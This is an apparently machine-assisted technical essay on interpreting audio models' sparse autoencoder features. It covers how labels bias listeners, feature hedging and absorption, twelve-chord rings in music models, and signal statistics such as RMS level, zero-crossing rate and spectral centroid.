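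Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, start from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently, so a familiar word will often fit a machine's concept badly. For example, researchers found a unit in a language model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would give it a new word, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out. They also cite an experiment in which four top chess grandmasters learned new concepts taken from the chess program AlphaZero, so people can sometimes learn a machine's unfamiliar concepts.

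Hewitt and colleagues accept that a long description in existing words may be possible for any concept, but object that it would be cumbersome and hard to combine with other words, as "house" combines with "boat" in "houseboat". That is a fair point about communication, but it matters less for naming features, where a clumsy sentence is good enough if it predicts when the feature is active.

A later experiment gives the reply some support. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) taught a language model a new word for each of seven kinds of response, such as very short or flattering ones. They then asked the model what each word meant and put its answer into the prompt in place of the word. On average, the new words closed 92% of the gap between the model's usual responses and the training examples. The model's long descriptions,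 a few sentences of ordinary English, closed 83%, while its best single-word synonyms closed only 39%.

However, people had chosen all seven concepts, so the experiment can't show that English would suffice for a concept no person has thought of. The test also measured whether the descriptions worked on a model. In an informal trial, the model gave "lack" as a synonym for a word that meant single-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" cut its responses from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8, but few people would guess that meaning. Something similar could explain the Qwen3-TTS names that worked for Gemini but barely helped the crowd workers.

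*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines "alien concepts" as concepts that nobody could translate into human terms, even with effort. It conjectures that few or none of them are vital to a model's behaviour, and says the whole field depends on this conjecture. None of the audio studies has identified a feature that clearly needs this explanation, and it is hard to justify calling a feature alien when captioners still miss sounds as easy to name as the syllable "ba".

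### How an expected label changes what people hear

Speech research shows how strongly listeners' expectations can affect what they hear. Sine-wave speech replaces a voice with two or three pure tones that follow its main resonances. According to *Early recognition of speech*, people new to it first hear unrelated tones that change in pitch and loudness. In a pilot test for *Neural Representation of Articulable and Inarticulable Novel Sound Contrasts*, eleven listeners heard vowels reduced to two tones and described them with terms such as "chirps", "bird sounds" or "robot sounds", never as speech. But *Rapid Enhancement of Subcortical Neural Responses to Sine-Wave Speech* explains that people understand sine-wave sentences well after a little instruction or training.

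The right label can reveal a pattern that a listener would otherwise miss, even though the recording hasn't changed. Sohoglu, Peelle and colleagues (2013) found a similar effect with written words in *Top-Down Influences of Written Text on Perceived Clarity of Degraded Speech*. Speech reduced to bands of noise seemed clearer when people saw the text before hearing it than when they saw it afterwards. The benefit declined once the text came more than 120 milliseconds after the speech began. Researchers disagree about whether the text changes early hearing or only a later decision. Either way, the sound seems to fit the words better to someone rating a feature's label.

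A wrong label can also change what people hear. Beck, Kardatzki and Ethofer (2014), in *Mondegreens and Soramimi as a Method to Induce Misperceptions of Speech Content*, studied song lyrics that people can mishear as other words. Showing listeners the wrong words made some of them hear those words. The effect was stronger in people who already knew the alternative version, but knowing the song did not affect whether the mishearing occurred.

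Knowing what a sound is does not always change how people hear it. *Is the auditory system cognitively penetrable?* discusses the McGurk illusion, in which people usually hear "da" when the sound "ba" is played over a video of someone mouthing "ga". The illusion persists after listeners learn which syllable is playing. That counts against the idea that any label can make people hear anything, but it also suggests that warning listeners about a bias may not remove it.

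These experiments used speech and lyrics, and nobody seems to have repeated them with SAE features. The nearest evidence is a small observation in Kim and colleagues' study of text features. One of their three experts read the suggested explanations before the examples. For one feature, this expert searched for the suggested idea, "missing", found few matches and rejected the explanation, but accepted it after later noticing phrases such as "citation omitted". The expert reversed three judgements in this way, while the two who studied the examples first did not have this problem. This is only one person, but writing down a description before reading the machine's takes almost no effort.

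The listening studies of audio features mostly lack this safeguard. Singh and colleagues' participants saw the candidate labels along with the clips, so some of their confidence may have come from the labels. Faisal and colleagues' experts wrote their own descriptions, which closely matched the generated names. This match would be reassuring if the experts wrote their descriptions before seeing the names. The paper doesn't specify whether they did, but blind listening tests can settle such doubts.

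### Sounds made to excite a unit

A researcher can avoid choosing clips from a dataset by constructing a sound that activates a unit as strongly as possible. *Rough experiments in feature audiation* (2021), an informal blog post, describes trying this on wav2vec 2.0, a speech model that, like HuBERT, outputs 768 numbers every 20 milliseconds. The method starts from random frequencies, turns them into a waveform and runs it through the model. It then adjusts the frequencies to raise one unit's activation at one moment, while discouraging activity in neighbouring units and encouraging silence elsewhere. Small shifts in time and added noise help keep the result from depending on tiny details.

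The sounds for units in the early transformer layers were "faintly speech-like", and the post suggests only that they might represent phonemes or parts of phonemes. Raising a unit's activation across the whole clip produced chaotic noise with some repeating elements.

Such sounds are hard to recognise partly because they don't have to resemble anything a voice or an object could produce. They are also more extreme than the top clips in any dataset, so they may be even less typical of what usually activates the unit. The post worked with single raw units, which may respond to several patterns at once, so a sound built for an SAE feature might be easier to name.

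The University of Maryland's *Sonification* (2021) gives a more encouraging account of speech recognition models. Its researchers turned the models' internal features into sound and heard simple sounds and phonemes in the shallow layers, and words or parts of words in the deep ones. The difference may come from the models, since speech recognition training rewards a network for telling words apart. But expectation may also have influenced what the researchers heard, because they knew that image models progress from edges to whole objects and presumably knew which layer they were playing. A listener who didn't know the layer would be a better judge of sounds that only half resemble speech.

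## When does a feature mix several patterns, or hold only part of one?

Some features don't follow a single pattern, and better clips and more careful listening don't help with those. An SAE with too few features tends to merge patterns that occur together. One with many features can have a feature that misses some instances of its pattern, or can split a pattern into pieces that make little sense alone.

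### Why a small dictionary merges patterns

Suppose an audio model represents clapping and cheering as two perpendicular vectors of length 1. When both sounds are present, the activations are the sum of the two vectors. Clapping occurs alone in 4% of frames, cheering occurs alone in another 4%, and they occur together in 2%. The other 90% of frames contain neither.

Now train an SAE with only one feature. To keep the sums short, let the encoder and decoder share one direction $d$ of length 1, and leave out the offsets. The feature's strength in a frame is $d \cdot x$, and the reconstruction is that strength times $d$. The squared error is then:

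$$\lVert x - (d \cdot x)\,d \rVert^2 = \lVert x \rVert^2 - (d \cdot x)^2$$

The feature could match clapping exactly, or it could point halfway between clapping and cheering:

| Frame contains | Share of frames | Error if $d$ matches clapping | Error if $d$ is halfway |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Clapping alone | 4% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Cheering alone | 4% | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 2% | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 90% | 0 | 0 |
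| Expected error | | 0.06 | 0.04 |

The halfway direction has a third less error than the clapping direction. If $\theta$ is the angle between $d$ and the clapping direction, the expected error is $0.06 - 0.02\sin 2\theta$, which is lowest at 45 degrees. Training therefore pushes the feature to an even mixture.

The merged feature has a strength of 0.71 (1/√2) for either sound alone and 1.41 for both together. Its top clips will all be of crowds clapping and cheering at once, so a listener might name it "enthusiastic audience". But 80% of the frames where it is active contain only one of the two sounds. Someone clapping alone in a kitchen would activate it at half its maximum strength, which doesn't fit the name. Real sounds also vary in strength, so a very strong clap could appear among the top clips without any cheering and make them look less consistent.

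A second feature would solve the problem. One feature could match clapping and the other cheering, and the error would fall to zero.

Leaving out the offsets slightly overstates the benefit of merging. An offset can add a small constant amount of cheering to every reconstruction, which lowers the error of the pure clapping feature from 0.06 to about 0.056. The halfway direction still has a lower error, 0.04. But if each sound still occurred in 6% of frames and they coincided only by chance, in 0.36% of frames, both directions would have an error of about 0.056, and merging would not reduce the error. In this example, merging helps because the two sounds occur together more often than they would by chance.

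### Feature hedging

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso named this problem in *Feature Hedging* (2025). Feature hedging happens when an SAE has fewer features than the model has patterns, and the patterns are correlated. A feature that mainly tracks one pattern then also contains part of another pattern that has no feature of its own.

The first experiments to show this used artificial data and a single feature. In one, the second pattern occurred only when the first did, in a fifth of cases. The feature contained the second pattern at about a quarter of the strength of the first, close to the 0.24 that the arithmetic from the clapping example gives for these frequencies.

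A stronger sparsity penalty did not help in that experiment, because including the second pattern never made the feature active more often. A stronger penalty did help when the patterns were only loosely correlated. When the patterns tended not to occur together, the feature contained a negative amount of the second one. In audio, a feature for speech might then weaken whenever music is playing, which would be hard to work out from clips of speech alone.

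Chanin and colleagues then looked for hedging in SAEs trained on two small language models. They added 64 features to a trained SAE and continued training both it and a copy without the new features. If an old feature had contained part of a pattern that now had its own feature, the old feature's direction should change along the new one's. The old features did change more along the new features' directions than along random ones, for every dictionary size from 128 to 65,536. The effect was much larger in dictionaries of 4,096 features or fewer.

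In one case, researchers added a single feature to a dictionary of 8,192, and it came to track style sheets in web page code. The old feature that lost the most in the new feature's direction tracked "rel", an attribute web pages use when linking to style sheets and other files.

None of the audio studies described so far includes this test. Aparin and colleagues used 6,144 features, which isn't far above the sizes where hedging was severe in language models. They also used Batch-Top-K, which seemed to hedge more than the L1 penalty did. But a small speech model may represent fewer patterns than a language model, so the comparison is rough. A dictionary four times larger barely improved their reconstructions, which is mildly reassuring because separating merged patterns should reduce the error.

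### Feature absorption

A larger dictionary worsens a different problem, feature absorption, in which a specific feature takes over part of a more general one. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), who named the problem in *A is for Absorption*, found features that seemed to track a general pattern but were inactive in certain cases, where a more specific feature was active instead.

A feature can mix several patterns, or hold only part of one, because SAE training rewards sparsity. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for laughter and another for giggling, which is always also laughter. The SAE could rebuild a giggle by activating both features at a strength of 1. If the giggling feature's direction were instead the sum of the two, scaled to length 1, that feature alone could rebuild the giggle just as well at a strength of 1.41. The SAE would then need one active feature instead of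 two, and the total strength would fall from 2 to 1.41. An L1 penalty favours the lower total, and under Top-K the SAE can use the freed slot for another pattern.

The laughter feature would then be active on every laugh except giggles. All its top clips would contain laughter, so "laughter" would describe them accurately. But the feature would be inactive on new recordings of giggles, despite its name, and the top clips would not show why.

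Chanin and colleagues found a clear case of a feature holding only part of a pattern in the language model Gemma 2 2B. Feature 6510 was active on words beginning with "s", with an F1 score of 0.81, but not on "short". A separate feature, 1085, was active on "short" in its various spellings. Its direction resembled the "starts with S" direction only about a fifth as much as feature 6510's did, but its activation on "short" was about five times as strong, so it contributed a similar amount. When they removed the "starts with S" component from feature 1085, the feature no longer had a significant effect on the model's ability to name the word's first letter.

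Absorption appeared in every SAE tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones. The measure counts a case only when one feature has a much larger effect than all the others, so the true rate is probably higher.

Absorption differs from feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary divides one pattern into finer ones. Splitting gave one dictionary separate features for words beginning with a lower-case "l" and words beginning with a capital "L", both of which are easy to name. A feature for "words beginning with S, except *short*" is much harder to name because the exception looks arbitrary.

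| | Feature hedging | Feature absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the feature | It contains part of another pattern | It is inactive on some cases of its own pattern |
| Cause in training | Lower reconstruction error | Greater sparsity |
| Effect of a larger dictionary | Less hedging | More absorption |
| What a listener may notice | Activity the name doesn't explain | Gaps the name doesn't explain |

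Dictionary size affects absorption and hedging in opposite ways, so no size avoids both. Matryoshka SAEs, which train small dictionaries nested inside larger ones, reduce absorption, but their inner dictionaries hedge more. In *Feature Hedging*, giving the inner dictionaries somewhat less weight in training improved most of the scores but removed neither problem.

### Neurons and a small dictionary in Whisper

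Audio researchers reported mixed units before most of this work on SAEs. In *Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper*, EllenaR (2023) studied neurons in the third of four encoder layers of Whisper tiny, the smallest Whisper model. EllenaR listened to the top clips from a set of 10,000, each two seconds long, and named 40 of the first 50 neurons. Most of the names were speech sounds, and eight listed alternatives, such as "b/d".

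EllenaR listened to clips from across the whole activation range. Some neurons that had seemed to respond to a single phoneme responded to different phonemes at different activation strengths. One responded to "sh", "ch" and "j", and another to "c" and "g". EllenaR concluded that both were polysemantic. Readers can hear examples on the web page for *Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper*.

The first is the "j" neuron that Sadov was reluctant to call polysemantic. If a weaker activation only means that the sound is less clearly a "j", the neuron responds to one graded concept.

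Phonetics supports this view for both neurons. Speakers make "sh", "ch" and "j" with the tongue in roughly the same place, and all three contain a hiss. If "c" and "g" are the hard sounds, as the neuron's label "c/q" suggests, speakers make both by closing off the back of the mouth. They differ mainly in whether the vocal folds vibrate. A phonetician would call both velar stops and could name the neuron that. The neurons look mixed partly because English spells these sounds with different letters.

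Sadov saw a problem in the negative activations. The first neuron was often slightly negative just before and after a strong positive peak. In another neuron, both the strongest positive and the strongest negative activations fell on "m". If that neuron measured resemblance to "m", its lowest values should fall on sounds very unlike "m".

But these dips probably come from the model's activation function, GELU. Sadov measured the neurons just after this function, which turns strongly negative inputs into almost zero and passes large positive inputs through almost unchanged. Its lowest output, −0.17, occurs at an input of about −0.75. When a neuron's input rises smoothly from strongly negative to strongly positive and falls back again, its output must dip below zero on the way up and on the way down. The dips Sadov describes lay between −0.17 and −0.15, near this minimum. They probably mark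 the edges of the same sound, so they are only weak evidence against a graded concept.

Sadov also trained an SAE with only 200 features on the output of the same layer. Its features tended to respond to groups of similar-sounding phonemes, such as "ch" and "sh". Sadov suggested that 200 features were probably too few to separate every relevant pattern. This layer of Whisper tiny outputs 384 activations per frame, so the SAE had fewer features than the layer had dimensions, while most SAEs have several times more features than dimensions.

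However, English has only about 44 phonemes, so a dictionary of 200 could in principle have had a feature for each. The clapping example doesn't explain the merging well either, since one speaker can't say "ch" and "sh" at once. Another possible cause is that the model represents similar sounds by similar directions.

Suppose the directions for "ch" and "sh" have a cosine of 0.8, each sound occurs in 4% of frames, and they never occur together. A single feature that matches "ch" has an expected error of 0.0144, while one halfway between the two has an error of 0.008. The halfway feature has a strength of 0.95 for either sound, so its top clips would include many of each, and a listener would quickly notice the mixture. The merged feature for clapping and cheering is much harder to detect because every top clip contains both sounds.

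### Concepts spread over many features

A concept can also be spread over many features. Aparin and colleagues tested this with recordings of five people reading out the letters of the alphabet. They ranked the features in HuBERT's last layer by how well each separated the spoken letter "A" from other vowels. They removed features one by one, starting with the best, and trained a new classifier on the rest after each removal. They had to remove 1,152 features, about 19% of the dictionary, to almost erase "A". The other vowels stayed recognisable until more than 27% of the dictionary was gone.

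Erasing accent took the removal of even more features, about 2,000 or a third of the dictionary, in a test with speakers of American, British, Indian, Irish and Scottish English. In the language-model work cited for comparison, removing tens of features was enough to erase concepts such as gender or occupation.

When Aparin and colleagues instead added features one at a time, starting with the best, one or two were enough to recognise a single vowel with high accuracy. The removal test gives much higher numbers because it continues until a classifier can't find even faint traces of the vowel in the remaining features, most of which may mainly follow other patterns. These numbers therefore don't mean that a vowel consists of a thousand nameless fragments.

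The result also depends heavily on the classifier. With standard regularisation, which discourages large weights, erasing a vowel took only 160 to 400 features. Aparin and colleagues trust the higher figure from the unregularised classifier more, because a regularised one could miss information that is still there. But they acknowledge that the unregularised classifier had more features than training examples and was numerically unstable. Neither figure measures how many features respond mainly to "A", which someone trying to name them would want to know.

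Accent is probably spread across many features for a simpler reason. It consists of many cues, including vowels, rhythm and intonation. A feature for a rolled "r" would help identify some Scottish speakers, but its best name would still be "rolled r". A classifier can use thousands of such features to recognise accents, even if each one has a clear name.

*AudioSAE* provides better evidence for fragments in its comparison of features with brain activity. Aparin and colleagues tested 1,000 HuBERT features and 1,000 Whisper features on an audiobook. About 15 of the HuBERT features and 10 of the Whisper features correlated with electrical activity in listeners' brains. Many of these features were active mostly on particular vowels, but not every time those vowels occurred. Absorption could explain these gaps, but the features might instead follow only stressed vowels, or only vowels next to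 certain consonants. The study does not distinguish between these explanations.

### Features that make sense in sets of twelve

Some features are hard to name alone but easy to name as part of a set. In *From Isolated Feature to Orbits*, Lin and Xia looked for such sets in two music models, MuQ and MusicFM. They used the fact that Western music divides the octave into twelve semitones. Moving a C major chord up one semitone makes it C-sharp major, and after twelve moves it is C major again.

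They made copies of each recording at neighbouring pitches and trained three SAEs together, each on audio one semitone higher than the last. At every moment, all three had to use the same feature numbers. For example, if feature 500 in the first SAE was active on a C major chord, feature 500 in the second SAE also had to be active at that moment, when its input was C-sharp major. This encouraged each feature number to represent the same kind of chord in all three SAEs, one semitone higher in each successive SAE.

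To find the sets, Lin and Xia took a feature in the middle SAE, looked up the feature with the same number in the next SAE, and searched the middle SAE for the feature whose direction was closest to that feature's direction. This gave them the middle SAE's feature for the chord one semitone higher. They also checked each match in reverse, using the lower SAE. Repeating the search produced a path from feature to feature. Some paths returned to their starting point after twelve steps, forming a ring that Lin and Xia call an orbit. A feature that led straight back to itself probably responded to something unrelated to pitch, such as an instrument or a rhythm.

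Both models had a ring for major chords and another for minor chords. Labelling one or a few features in a ring was enough to label the rest. With the chord boundaries supplied, the MuQ rings scored 86.2% at identifying chord roots in a set of Japanese pop songs, compared with 86.0% for a classifier trained on labelled chords.

The "E-flat chords" feature, which actually follows the fourth note of the key, was part of a ring that appeared only in MuQ. In minor keys, the ring tended to follow the relative major, the major key that uses the same notes. Lin and Xia had expected similar rings for the first and fifth notes of the key, but found neither.

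The method could be creating this structure, since it shifts the music by exactly one twelfth of an octave. Lin and Xia acknowledge that the step size and the mostly Western training music may have influenced the size of the rings. But an ordinary SAE, trained without pitch shifting, contained features that identified a song's key almost as well. On the largest test set, they were right for 56.6% of songs, compared with 56.9% for the ring (counting relative major and minor keys as the same). However, Lin and Xia needed a classifier trained on labelled music to find these features, and little in the ordinary SAE shows that they belong together.

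The rings were not always clear. In a C minor pop song, the activations were broad and overlapped between chords, and blues and hip-hop were harder to interpret than other genres. Some rings appeared only when Lin and Xia allowed several possible links from each feature instead of one. The approach also requires a known transformation, such as shifting the pitch for chords, and there is no obvious equivalent for turning one kind of laughter into another.

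### Telling a mixture from a broad concept or a fragment

A confusing set of clips could come from a mixture of unrelated patterns, from one broad concept, or from a fragment of a concept. Three tests help to tell these apart:

| Test | Mixture | Broad concept | Fragment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster clips from the whole activation range | Separate groups with little in common | One spread-out group, or groups that share a property | One tight group, with very similar sounds that don't activate the feature |
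| Add features and continue training | The feature loses one of its patterns | It stays the same or splits into related parts | It changes little, or becomes even narrower |
| Transform the input | Each pattern activates it separately | Its strength follows one property | It becomes inactive and a related feature becomes active |

For the clustering test, the researcher needs clips from the feature's whole range of activation strengths, along with similar clips that don't activate it. Without the inactive clips, the researcher can't detect a fragment. In the laughter example, the active clips would form one convincing group, and the missing giggles would appear only among the inactive clips. The researcher should cluster the clips by the model's full activations, or by the other active features, because the feature's own strength doesn't show whether two clips are similar.

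Separate clusters don't prove that a feature is a mixture. The sounds "sh" and "ch" might form two clusters because English has few sounds in between. An engineer can make the missing sounds by gradually shortening the hiss at the start of "shop" until it sounds like "chop". A feature that follows one graded concept should stay active throughout, while one that responds to two unrelated patterns should weaken in the middle, where the sound is a poor example of either.

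The test with a larger dictionary works best when the researcher adds features to the existing SAE, as in *Feature Hedging*, because retraining from scratch with a different random seed also changes many features. In the clapping example, adding a second feature would let the first go back to representing only clapping. Its strength for clapping alone would rise from 0.71 to 1, and its strength for cheering alone would fall from 0.71 to 0. Features can also drift with further training, so the researcher should train a copy without the added features for the same time as a comparison.

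A feature that splits in a larger dictionary did not necessarily mix several patterns, because broad concepts also split, as "words beginning with L" did. The two cases differ in whether the resulting features have anything in common, which is partly a matter of judgement. Adding features can also make absorption worse, so a larger dictionary is unlikely to restore a feature that holds only part of a pattern. A smaller dictionary might reunite the fragments, but with more risk of hedging.

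Transforming the input usually takes the least compute of any test, because it needs no further training. For the merged audience feature, a researcher could play the claps and cheers separately and then together. Feature strengths of about 0.7, 0.7 and 1.4 would suggest that the feature adds up two patterns. A feature for noisy sounds in general would also respond to equally noisy rain, but the merged feature would not.

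If the feature is a fragment, the researcher should also check which other features turn on when it turns off. Moving a chord up a semitone would turn off one feature in a ring and turn on the next. Turning a laugh into a giggle would turn off an incomplete laughter feature and turn on the giggling feature. Pitch-shifting software can leave audible traces, so a useful control is to shift the recording up and back down. The feature should respond to the result as it did to the original.

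### Do single neurons already have one job?

Hedging and absorption are faults of the SAE, so a model's own neurons can't have them. Late-2026 studies by Cammarata and by Shone and Dunlap suggest that most neurons in language models have one main function. If that is right, some mixed SAE features may come from the dictionary rather than the model.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons in language models are as sparse a basis as SAE features. Roughly, a researcher doesn't need more neurons than SAE features to trace how a model produces an answer. They traced this using neurons directly, without training an SAE. But sparsity does not make a unit easy to name, because a model could use only a few neurons for a task even if each had several jobs.

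The best audio evidence is still EllenaR's inspection of Whisper tiny, which looked at neurons at the inner step of a layer, the same kind that the language-model studies examined. One listener could name 40 of the 50 neurons, and even the two that EllenaR called polysemantic responded to related sounds. Sadov also found that neurons in this layer corresponded well to interpretable features, but considered some of them polysemantic.

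This is encouraging, but it covers only 50 neurons in one layer of a very small model. EllenaR named most of them from their top clips and left ten unnamed. In a comment on the post, EllenaR reported finding no "listenable" features in the first two layers, and guessed that those neurons respond to frequency patterns instead of recognisable sounds. The claim that most neurons respond to one pattern may therefore hold in some layers of an audio model and be very hard to check by ear in others.

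None of the audio studies described so far repeats Shone and Dunlap's test of whether a neuron contributes unrelated concepts at the same time. Whisper would be a good place to start, because its neurons are already available, so nobody would have to train a dictionary first.

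## When does a feature follow a low-level property of the sound?

Some features are hard to name by ear even though they follow a single pattern, because the pattern is a measurable property such as loudness or brightness. EllenaR suspected something like this of the neurons in Whisper tiny's first two layers. The clips that activate such a feature most can sound unrelated, since a shout, a drill and a cymbal crash may all be equally loud. A formula can often describe the feature accurately, but the researcher has to think to measure the right property and then rule out others that vary with it.

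### Five signal statistics

A signal statistic is a number that a program calculates directly from the sound. *Communicating Sound Through Natural Language* (2026) uses 47 of them. The five below are probably the first to try on a feature that nobody can name.

Take one frame with $N$ samples, $s_1$ to $s_N$. At 16,000 samples a second, a 20-millisecond frame has 320. The root-mean-square (RMS) level measures how strong the signal is:

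$$\text{RMS} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} s_n^2}$$

Researchers often use it as a stand-in for loudness, although perceived loudness also depends on frequency.

The zero-crossing rate is the share of neighbouring samples between which the waveform changes sign:

$$\text{ZCR} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n=2}^{N} \mathbb{1}[s_n s_{n-1} < 0]$$

The term $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The rate is high for a hissing "s" and low for most vowels.

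The spectral centroid is the average frequency in the sound, with each frequency $f_k$ weighted by its strength $A_k$:

$$C = \frac{\sum_k f_k A_k}{\sum_k A_k}$$

Listeners tend to hear a high centroid as brightness.

Onset strength measures how much energy has appeared since the previous frame. If $L_{t,b}$ is the logarithm of the energy in frequency band $b$ at frame $t$, and there are $B$ bands, one common version is:

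$$O_t = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \max(0,\; L_{t,b} - L_{t-1,b})$$

Decreases count as zero, so the start of a note scores high and its end scores close to nothing.

Fundamental frequency, or F0, is the rate at which a periodic sound repeats, which listeners hear as pitch. A simple way to estimate it is to shift a copy of the waveform by $\tau$ samples and find the shift, within a plausible range, at which the copy best matches the original:

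$$\tau^* = \arg\max_{\tau} \sum_n s_n s_{n+\tau}, \qquad F_0 = \frac{r}{\tau^*}$$

Here $r$ is the number of samples per second. At $r$ = 16,000, a voice that repeats every 160 samples has an F0 of 16,000 / 160 = 100 hertz. It also matches itself after 320 samples, so a poor estimator may return 50 hertz. Noise has no F0, but some programs still return a number for it.

### Why clips with the same value can sound unrelated

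Each statistic reduces a whole frame to one number, and very different sounds can produce the same number. For example, a pure whistle at 4,000 hertz and white noise, both recorded at 16,000 samples a second, have a zero-crossing rate of about 0.5. The whistle's waveform changes sign every second sample. In white noise, each sample is equally likely to be positive or negative, so neighbours differ in sign about half the time.

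The whistle and the noise also have the same centroid. All of the whistle's energy is at 4,000 hertz, while the noise's energy is spread evenly from 0 to 8,000 hertz, which averages 4,000. A feature that followed either statistic would be equally active on both sounds, and its top clips might include whistling, static and a leaking pipe.

A second measurement, spectral bandwidth, can separate the whistle and the noise. It is the spread of frequencies around the centroid, and it is close to zero for the whistle and about 2,300 hertz for the noise. If the feature's strength doesn't change between the two, it doesn't follow bandwidth.

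### Why training rewards these properties

An SAE's loss adds up errors over every frame, so a property that varies all the time can matter more than a striking but rare sound. Suppose a pattern has strength $a$ in a share $p$ of frames and is absent from the rest. Without a feature for it, the best the SAE can do is add the pattern's average strength to every reconstruction through the decoder's offset. The average squared error left over is the pattern's variance:

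$$p(1-p)\,a^2$$

Leaving out a sneeze that has a strength of 10 in one frame out of 10,000 adds about 0.01 to the mean squared error. If loudness varies from frame to frame with a standard deviation of 1, leaving it out adds 1, a hundred times as much. A loudness feature would use one of the $k$ available slots in most frames, but that is a small share when $k = 50$.

A feature can follow loudness only if the audio model represents loudness. A codec, which compresses sound and then rebuilds the waveform, has to preserve loudness and pitch to reproduce the sound correctly. A speech recogniser has less need for exact loudness, since the words are the same at any volume.

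Data preparation also affects whether a feature can follow loudness. Aparin and colleagues scaled each activation vector to length 1 before training their SAEs. If HuBERT represented loudness only by making these vectors longer, this step would remove that information. The SAEs could still learn features that follow loudness if it changed the vectors' direction.

### What probes recover

In *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders*, Paek, Zang and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on compressed representations from the codecs EnCodec and WavTokenizer and from the autoencoder behind the music generator DiffRhythm. They used about 31 hours of singing, chorales, drums, guitar and piano. A probe is a simple model that researchers train to predict a known property from a network's activations.

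They then trained linear probes to predict pitch, loudness and timbre from the SAE features, using F0, RMS level and spectral centroid as the measurements. Each probe had to choose the right bin:

| Property | Bins | Test accuracy |
|---|---:|---|
| Pitch | 66, one per semitone | 75% to 87% |
| Loudness | 20, equally spaced | 56% to 63% for EnCodec, 17% to 49% for the other two |
| Timbre | 20, equally spaced | 17% to 46% |

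Random guessing would be right 1.5% of the time with 66 bins and 5% of the time with 20. But equally spaced bins probably hold very unequal numbers of frames, so always choosing the fullest bin would be right more than 5% of the time. The lowest loudness and timbre scores may therefore be close to what a probe could get without using the features.

The design of the SAE may also have lowered the loudness scores. Paek and colleagues added a step that divides the feature strengths in each frame by their RMS value. If a louder sound raised every strength by the same factor, this step would remove the difference. The step can't be the whole explanation, because the EnCodec SAE also had it and its loudness scores were much higher.

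A probe's weights are more useful than its accuracy for naming features. The probe combines thousands of features, so its accuracy does not show that any one of them follows pitch. The contribution of feature $j$ to bin $k$ is the feature's strength multiplied by a single weight, so a researcher can look for features with large weights on a few neighbouring notes. Paek and colleagues also used the weights to edit sound. In a chorale recording, adding the weights for one property changed that property and left the others mostly unchanged.

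In *Beyond task performance*, Nolasco, Cauzinille and colleagues (2026) got nearly the opposite ranking for six models used in bioacoustics, the study of animal sounds. They calculated 88 statistics for each of 34,054 recordings of dogs, bats, birds, marine mammals, mosquitoes and human speech, and used probes to predict those statistics from each model's last layer. They scored the predictions with $R^2$, the share of a statistic's variation that the probe accounts for. The probes predicted loudness statistics best, at 0.76, and F0 statistics worst, at 0.33.

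Nolasco and colleagues averaged a layer's activations over each recording and gave the probe all the averages, without using an SAE. Their figures therefore describe the layer as a whole, not single features. Averaging may also have removed some information about properties that change quickly.

The low F0 score may be partly due to measurement error. The software used to measure pitch was designed for human speech, and if it misjudged the pitch of a bat, even a model that represented the pitch perfectly would get a low score. Pitch is much easier to measure in the mostly clean music that Paek and colleagues used, which may explain some of the difference between the studies. The scores are also on different scales and come from different kinds of model, so neither ranking is likely to hold for audio models in general.

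### Single units

In *Feature Encoding in VAE-based Audio Decoders*, McCallum and Grierson (2026) tested individual neurons instead of whole layers. They trained separate versions of RAVE, a model that generates sound in real time, on strings, drums and vocals. For each neuron, they calculated the rank correlation between its activation and a property of the sound across 500 clips. This correlation runs from −1 to 1, and its size shows how consistently one quantity rises or falls as the other rises.

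On natural recordings, the average size of the correlation between a feature and a property of the sound was 0.20 for both pitch and tempo, 0.27 for spectral bandwidth and 0.31 for spectral centroid. Shuffling the measurements at random produced correlations above about 0.09 only 5% of the time. The real correlations are therefore well above chance but weak, accounting for roughly 4% to 10% of the variation.

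About 73% of neurons were above the chance threshold for at least three of the four properties, so naming neurons by the threshold alone would give most of them at least three names. A few neurons had much stronger correlations than the average. When RAVE processed strings, the strongest correlation with the spectral centroid was about 0.90 in all three versions, so "brightness" would be a reasonable first guess for a neuron like that.

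Synthetic sounds produced higher averages, 0.45 for pitch and 0.76 for tempo, because only the tested property was supposed to vary. But the pitch test used sine tones. A sine tone's spectral centroid, a measure of brightness, equals its frequency, and its zero-crossing rate rises with frequency. A neuron that followed brightness would therefore look exactly like a pitch neuron in this test. Playing the same note with a dull tone and a bright one would distinguish them.

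These were ordinary neurons, and SAE features might be more selective. None of the audio studies described so far has measured how many of a dictionary's features closely follow a signal statistic.

### Averaging spectrograms around active frames

Some low-level patterns are easier to see than to calculate, for example in the averaged spectrograms that Aparin and colleagues used. If $t_1$ to $t_M$ are the active frames and $S(t,b)$ is the log energy in band $b$ at frame $t$, the average is:

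$$\bar{S}(\tau,b) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} S(t_i+\tau,\,b)$$

For a one-second window, $\tau$ runs from about −25 to 25 frames. Energy that falls at the same time and frequency in most windows stays visible, and everything else blurs. The method therefore reveals silences, sudden starts and broad bands of noise well, but blurs pitch.

The method suited two of HuBERT's features, 3249 and 3081. The average for 3249 has most of its energy after the active frame, while the average for 3081 has most of its energy before it. Aparin and colleagues found both among the five features whose activity differed most between speech and other audio. Similar features appeared in several layers of both HuBERT and Whisper.

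Exactly what they mark is less clear. The study's main text describes the two features as marking the start and end of speech, but an appendix says the start and end of a word. In fluent speech, most words follow the previous one without a pause, so a feature that marks word beginnings would usually activate where there is sound energy on both sides. The lopsided averages therefore fit the first description better, unless many of the windows came from words spoken in isolation.

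Onset strength is another candidate for feature 3249, since a drum hit after a silence also puts all the energy after the active frame. The feature's stronger response to speech counts against this, but testing it on isolated drum hits would be a better check. Subtracting an average of randomly chosen windows from the same recordings also helps, because any average taken from speech recordings will look somewhat like speech, whatever the feature does.

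### Activity and strength

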